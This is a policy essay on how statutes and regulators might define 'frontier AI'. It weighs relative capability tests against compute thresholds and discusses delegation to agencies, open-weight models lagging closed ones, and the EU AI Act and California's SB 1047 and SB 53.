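The rankings of October 2026 show why the meaning of "match" matters. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on a capability index run by the research group Epoch AI, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was behind them, though closer to the frontier than Google had been since February. Gemini 4 Argon was not frontier AI if "match" means "equal", but it probably was if the word means "come within a few points of". AISI evidently thought it advanced enough to test that month.

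A law could set a margin in benchmark points, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that no measure of AI capability has equal units. A one-point gain on a benchmark may be a small improvement or a large one, unlike a rise of one degree Celsius, which is the same size anywhere on the scale. A five-point margin could therefore be strict one year and generous the next.

Time might be a better unit. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days had passed since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. A law could cover any model less than 90 days behind on this measure. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro would have qualified on 4 November 2026, when its weights came out and it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind and would no longer have qualified. The law would still have to name an index, and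 a model that leads in biology but trails in coding could rank very differently on different indices. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggested wording that would help by limiting future updates to models that are the most advanced so far in at least one field, or that substantially increase a named risk.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that a company that can't tell whether a law covers its model may do more than the law requires, to be safe, or may break the law by accident and face punishment. This uncertainty also harms the public through more litigation and weaker protection. The paper adds that capability is far harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder to measure than capability.

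By that reasoning, vagueness is a bigger problem for Anderljung et al.'s main definition, which depends on danger, than for the UK wording, which depends on capability.

### Leaving the details to a regulator

Legislators can state the aim in a statute and authorise a regulator to choose the tests, numbers and dates. US pesticide law similarly defines "pest" to include any organism that the regulator declares to be one, as Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) note in *Defining “Frontier AI”*.

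President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" broadly, by their performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, health or safety, and told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the department did so, the reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The broad definition resembles the danger-based one in Anderljung et al. (2023), while the interim thresholds gave companies a number they could check.

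This only works if the regulator keeps up, and US agencies are slow. Van Arsdale and Frazier give estimates of six months to over four years for a new rule. The Department of Transportation's average is a year and a half. A rule that named the leading models would be out of date long before it took effect. According to Raschka's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 set a new record on 1 September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 was leading by 3 December.

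US agencies can skip some of the usual rulemaking steps for "good cause". One agency relied on this exception for decades to set weekly limits on farm produce, because it couldn't predict markets and weather more than a month ahead. A regulator tracking the frontier could make a similar argument. But it couldn't write a regulation that automatically follows an outside index, because a US regulation has to specify which version of an outside standard it uses. Congress can write a statute that follows an outside source, as it did when it defined "drug" by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a regularly revised handbook.

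Courts could also reject an agency's interpretation of a vague definition. Under the Chevron doctrine, US judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an Energy Department rule that treated motors of up to three horsepower as "small electric motors". Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to be small, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. The Supreme Court has since ended the doctrine, so a court today would decide for itself which reading was more faithful to the statute. An agency that decided how close a "match" had to be could face the same kind of lawsuit, unless Congress had expressly told it to define the term. Even then, a power to set compute thresholds might not allow the agency to add a capability test later.

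None of these doctrines binds the UK. Parliament could let ministers set the details through secondary legislation, which is also the plan for the AI amendment to the cyber security bill.

### The overtaken developer

Even with precise wording, a developer could not reliably predict whether the definition would cover its model. Suppose a law uses the UK comparison and requires a safety plan before training and outside testing before release. In January, the best model scores 70 out of 100 for capability. A company starts training Elm, which it expects to score 75, so it writes the plan and arranges the testing. In June, a rival releases Fir, which scores 80. Elm is finished in July and scores 75 as expected, but the company no longer has to have it tested because it doesn't match Fir.

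The opposite surprise is worse for Elm's developer. Suppose it had heard that Fir was coming, expected Elm to trail, and skipped the safety plan. If the rival then postpones Fir until autumn, Elm leads the field in July, and its developer has already missed a duty that applied before training. Raschka points out that companies also keep some models private, so a developer can't simply look up how far ahead its rivals are.

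Under Anderljung et al.'s main definition, whether Elm counted as frontier AI would depend mostly on what it could do. Fir would still matter a little, because access to Elm would add less risk if everyone could already get the same dangerous help from Fir.

One remedy is to compare each model with those already released on the day its training starts. Elm would then stay covered whatever its rival did later. But if a third company began training an identical model the day after Fir's release, that model would not be covered, solely because of its start date. Each company would also still have to forecast its own model's score.

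A published list of reference models would help more. A regulator could name the leading models and publish their scores every six months, for example, and a developer would use the list in force when training began. This would settle who measures capabilities, which ones count and whether unreleased models matter. Arnold and Bernardo recommend similar regularity for updates in general, with reviews on a known schedule and advance notice of changes. A slightly outdated list would set the threshold too low and cover some models behind the frontier, which seems tolerable if the aim is safety.

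Van Arsdale and Frazier see a parallel with generic drugs, whose makers compare them with a particular approved drug. The parallel is useful because the reference product is known in advance. But a generic drug gets a lighter review for being similar to an approved one, whereas an AI model would face extra duties for being similar to a leading one. Generic drugs are therefore closer to the paper's comparison with models known to be safe.

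A regulator could also presume that any model above a compute threshold is covered unless its developer shows that it is well behind the leaders. Elm's developer would plan for the duties from the start and would have grounds to ask for relief once Fir was released. For models above the threshold, surprises could only reduce the burden. A developer whose low-compute model unexpectedly took the lead would still get no warning.

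### Rank is not danger

Even a perfectly predictable rule could cover the wrong models. A rule that covers only today's most advanced models stops covering a model once others overtake it, even though that model has become no safer. This problem is most serious for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed models, about twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap in hacking ability may be wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open-weight model on cyber security tests, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

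Read strictly, the UK wording covers none of these three models. Yet Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The definition in Anderljung et al. (2023) might still cover GLM-5.3, whatever its rank. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones, a dangerous ability that first appears in closed models will soon appear in models that anyone can download and that the UK wording, read strictly, does not cover.

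Defenders of a moving category can answer that it targets unfamiliar models, whose risks nobody has had time to study. *Legal Considerations* compares this approach to the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which requires a licence to make any "new" chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the chemicals that companies make, or once made, in the United States, and any chemical not on the list is new. Some listed chemicals may be dangerous, but regulators at least know about them.

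This is a good reason for regulating unfamiliar models, but it doesn't quite support the UK wording. A chemical stops being new only when the agency lists it, even if newer ones are invented first, whereas a model stops matching the leaders once a rival pulls far enough ahead, even if nobody has studied it. A rule based on familiarity would keep Elm covered until someone had tested it, and might also cover a weaker model with an unusual design. The argument works better for AISI, which has to choose where to look for new dangers, than for a law that sets when a company's duties end.

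Critics of the Bletchley summit also objected to its focus on severe risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that the narrow focus on frontier AI risked overlooking many other harms. Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as other possible priorities. Much weaker models can cause these harms, so a better definition of the frontier would not have answered the critics. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to laws on how people use AI. That division is sensible if such laws exist. In 2023, the government pointed to its white paper on AI regulation, but the law professor Lilian Edwards noted that the paper made no regulatory changes.

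### The record of fixed numbers

Fixed numbers avoid the problem of the overtaken developer, but they have become outdated quickly. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and according to *Legal Considerations* the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

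The figure of 10^26 operations began as a guess about how much computation the next frontier models would use. When Biden's order adopted it in 2023, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. Maldonado writes that Grok 3 was the first to pass 10^26, in February 2025. She cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that figure by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will presumably be well behind the most advanced models of the time.

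The threshold may also cover too few models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it, according to the company's figures, and backslashN quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less" compute. A commenter on the same thread noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more, so the threshold may still have covered the very best ones. Still, a single number can be over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, a possibility Arnold and Bernardo had called "entirely plausible" in 2025. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, makes this problem worse. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that provision with California's language.

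Other measures of training have similar problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone could lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. He would rather combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do.

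Lowering the compute threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but it could also cover smaller developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 operations because it would impose costs on those developers. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used a tenth of that or less, so a cutoff near Sacks's figure would have missed them. In October he had written that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That test is also relative to the frontier, so lawmakers would still need to define "true frontier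 companies".

### Laws that use both methods

The EU's AI Act uses a comparison much like the UK's as its legal test, defining "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64) by reference to the most advanced models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. Maldonado explains that a developer can rebut this by showing that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users, and can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

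This approach handles both Elm and the efficient Claude models fairly well. Elm's developer would know from its planned compute that the duties probably applied, and the Commission could still apply them to a leading model trained with unusually little compute. The Act calls the covered models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but its main test is still how a model ranks against others. If a developer can avoid the duties by showing that its model trails the leading ones, the developer of a dangerous open-weight model might avoid them too, unless the Commission designated that model on other grounds.

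The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 included a performance test alongside its compute threshold. The test compared a model with what 10^26 operations could achieve "in 2024". The date fixed the bar at one level of ability, so a rival's release could not change a developer's duties. The number of covered models would have grown every year as more developers passed that level. The reference point was also hypothetical. If Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in 2025, nobody could have tested such a model in 2024.

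According to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack, SB 53, the law California adopted, requires a yearly review that considers whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. All three considerations favour defining frontier AI by compute rather than capability.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 let the state's attorney general change the definitions. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*. This protects developers from sudden changes but could leave an outdated threshold in force for years. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) still listed which companies to cover among the choices California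 faced a year after the law passed. New York and Illinois now use the same threshold, so if California changes its own, its definition will differ from theirs until they follow.
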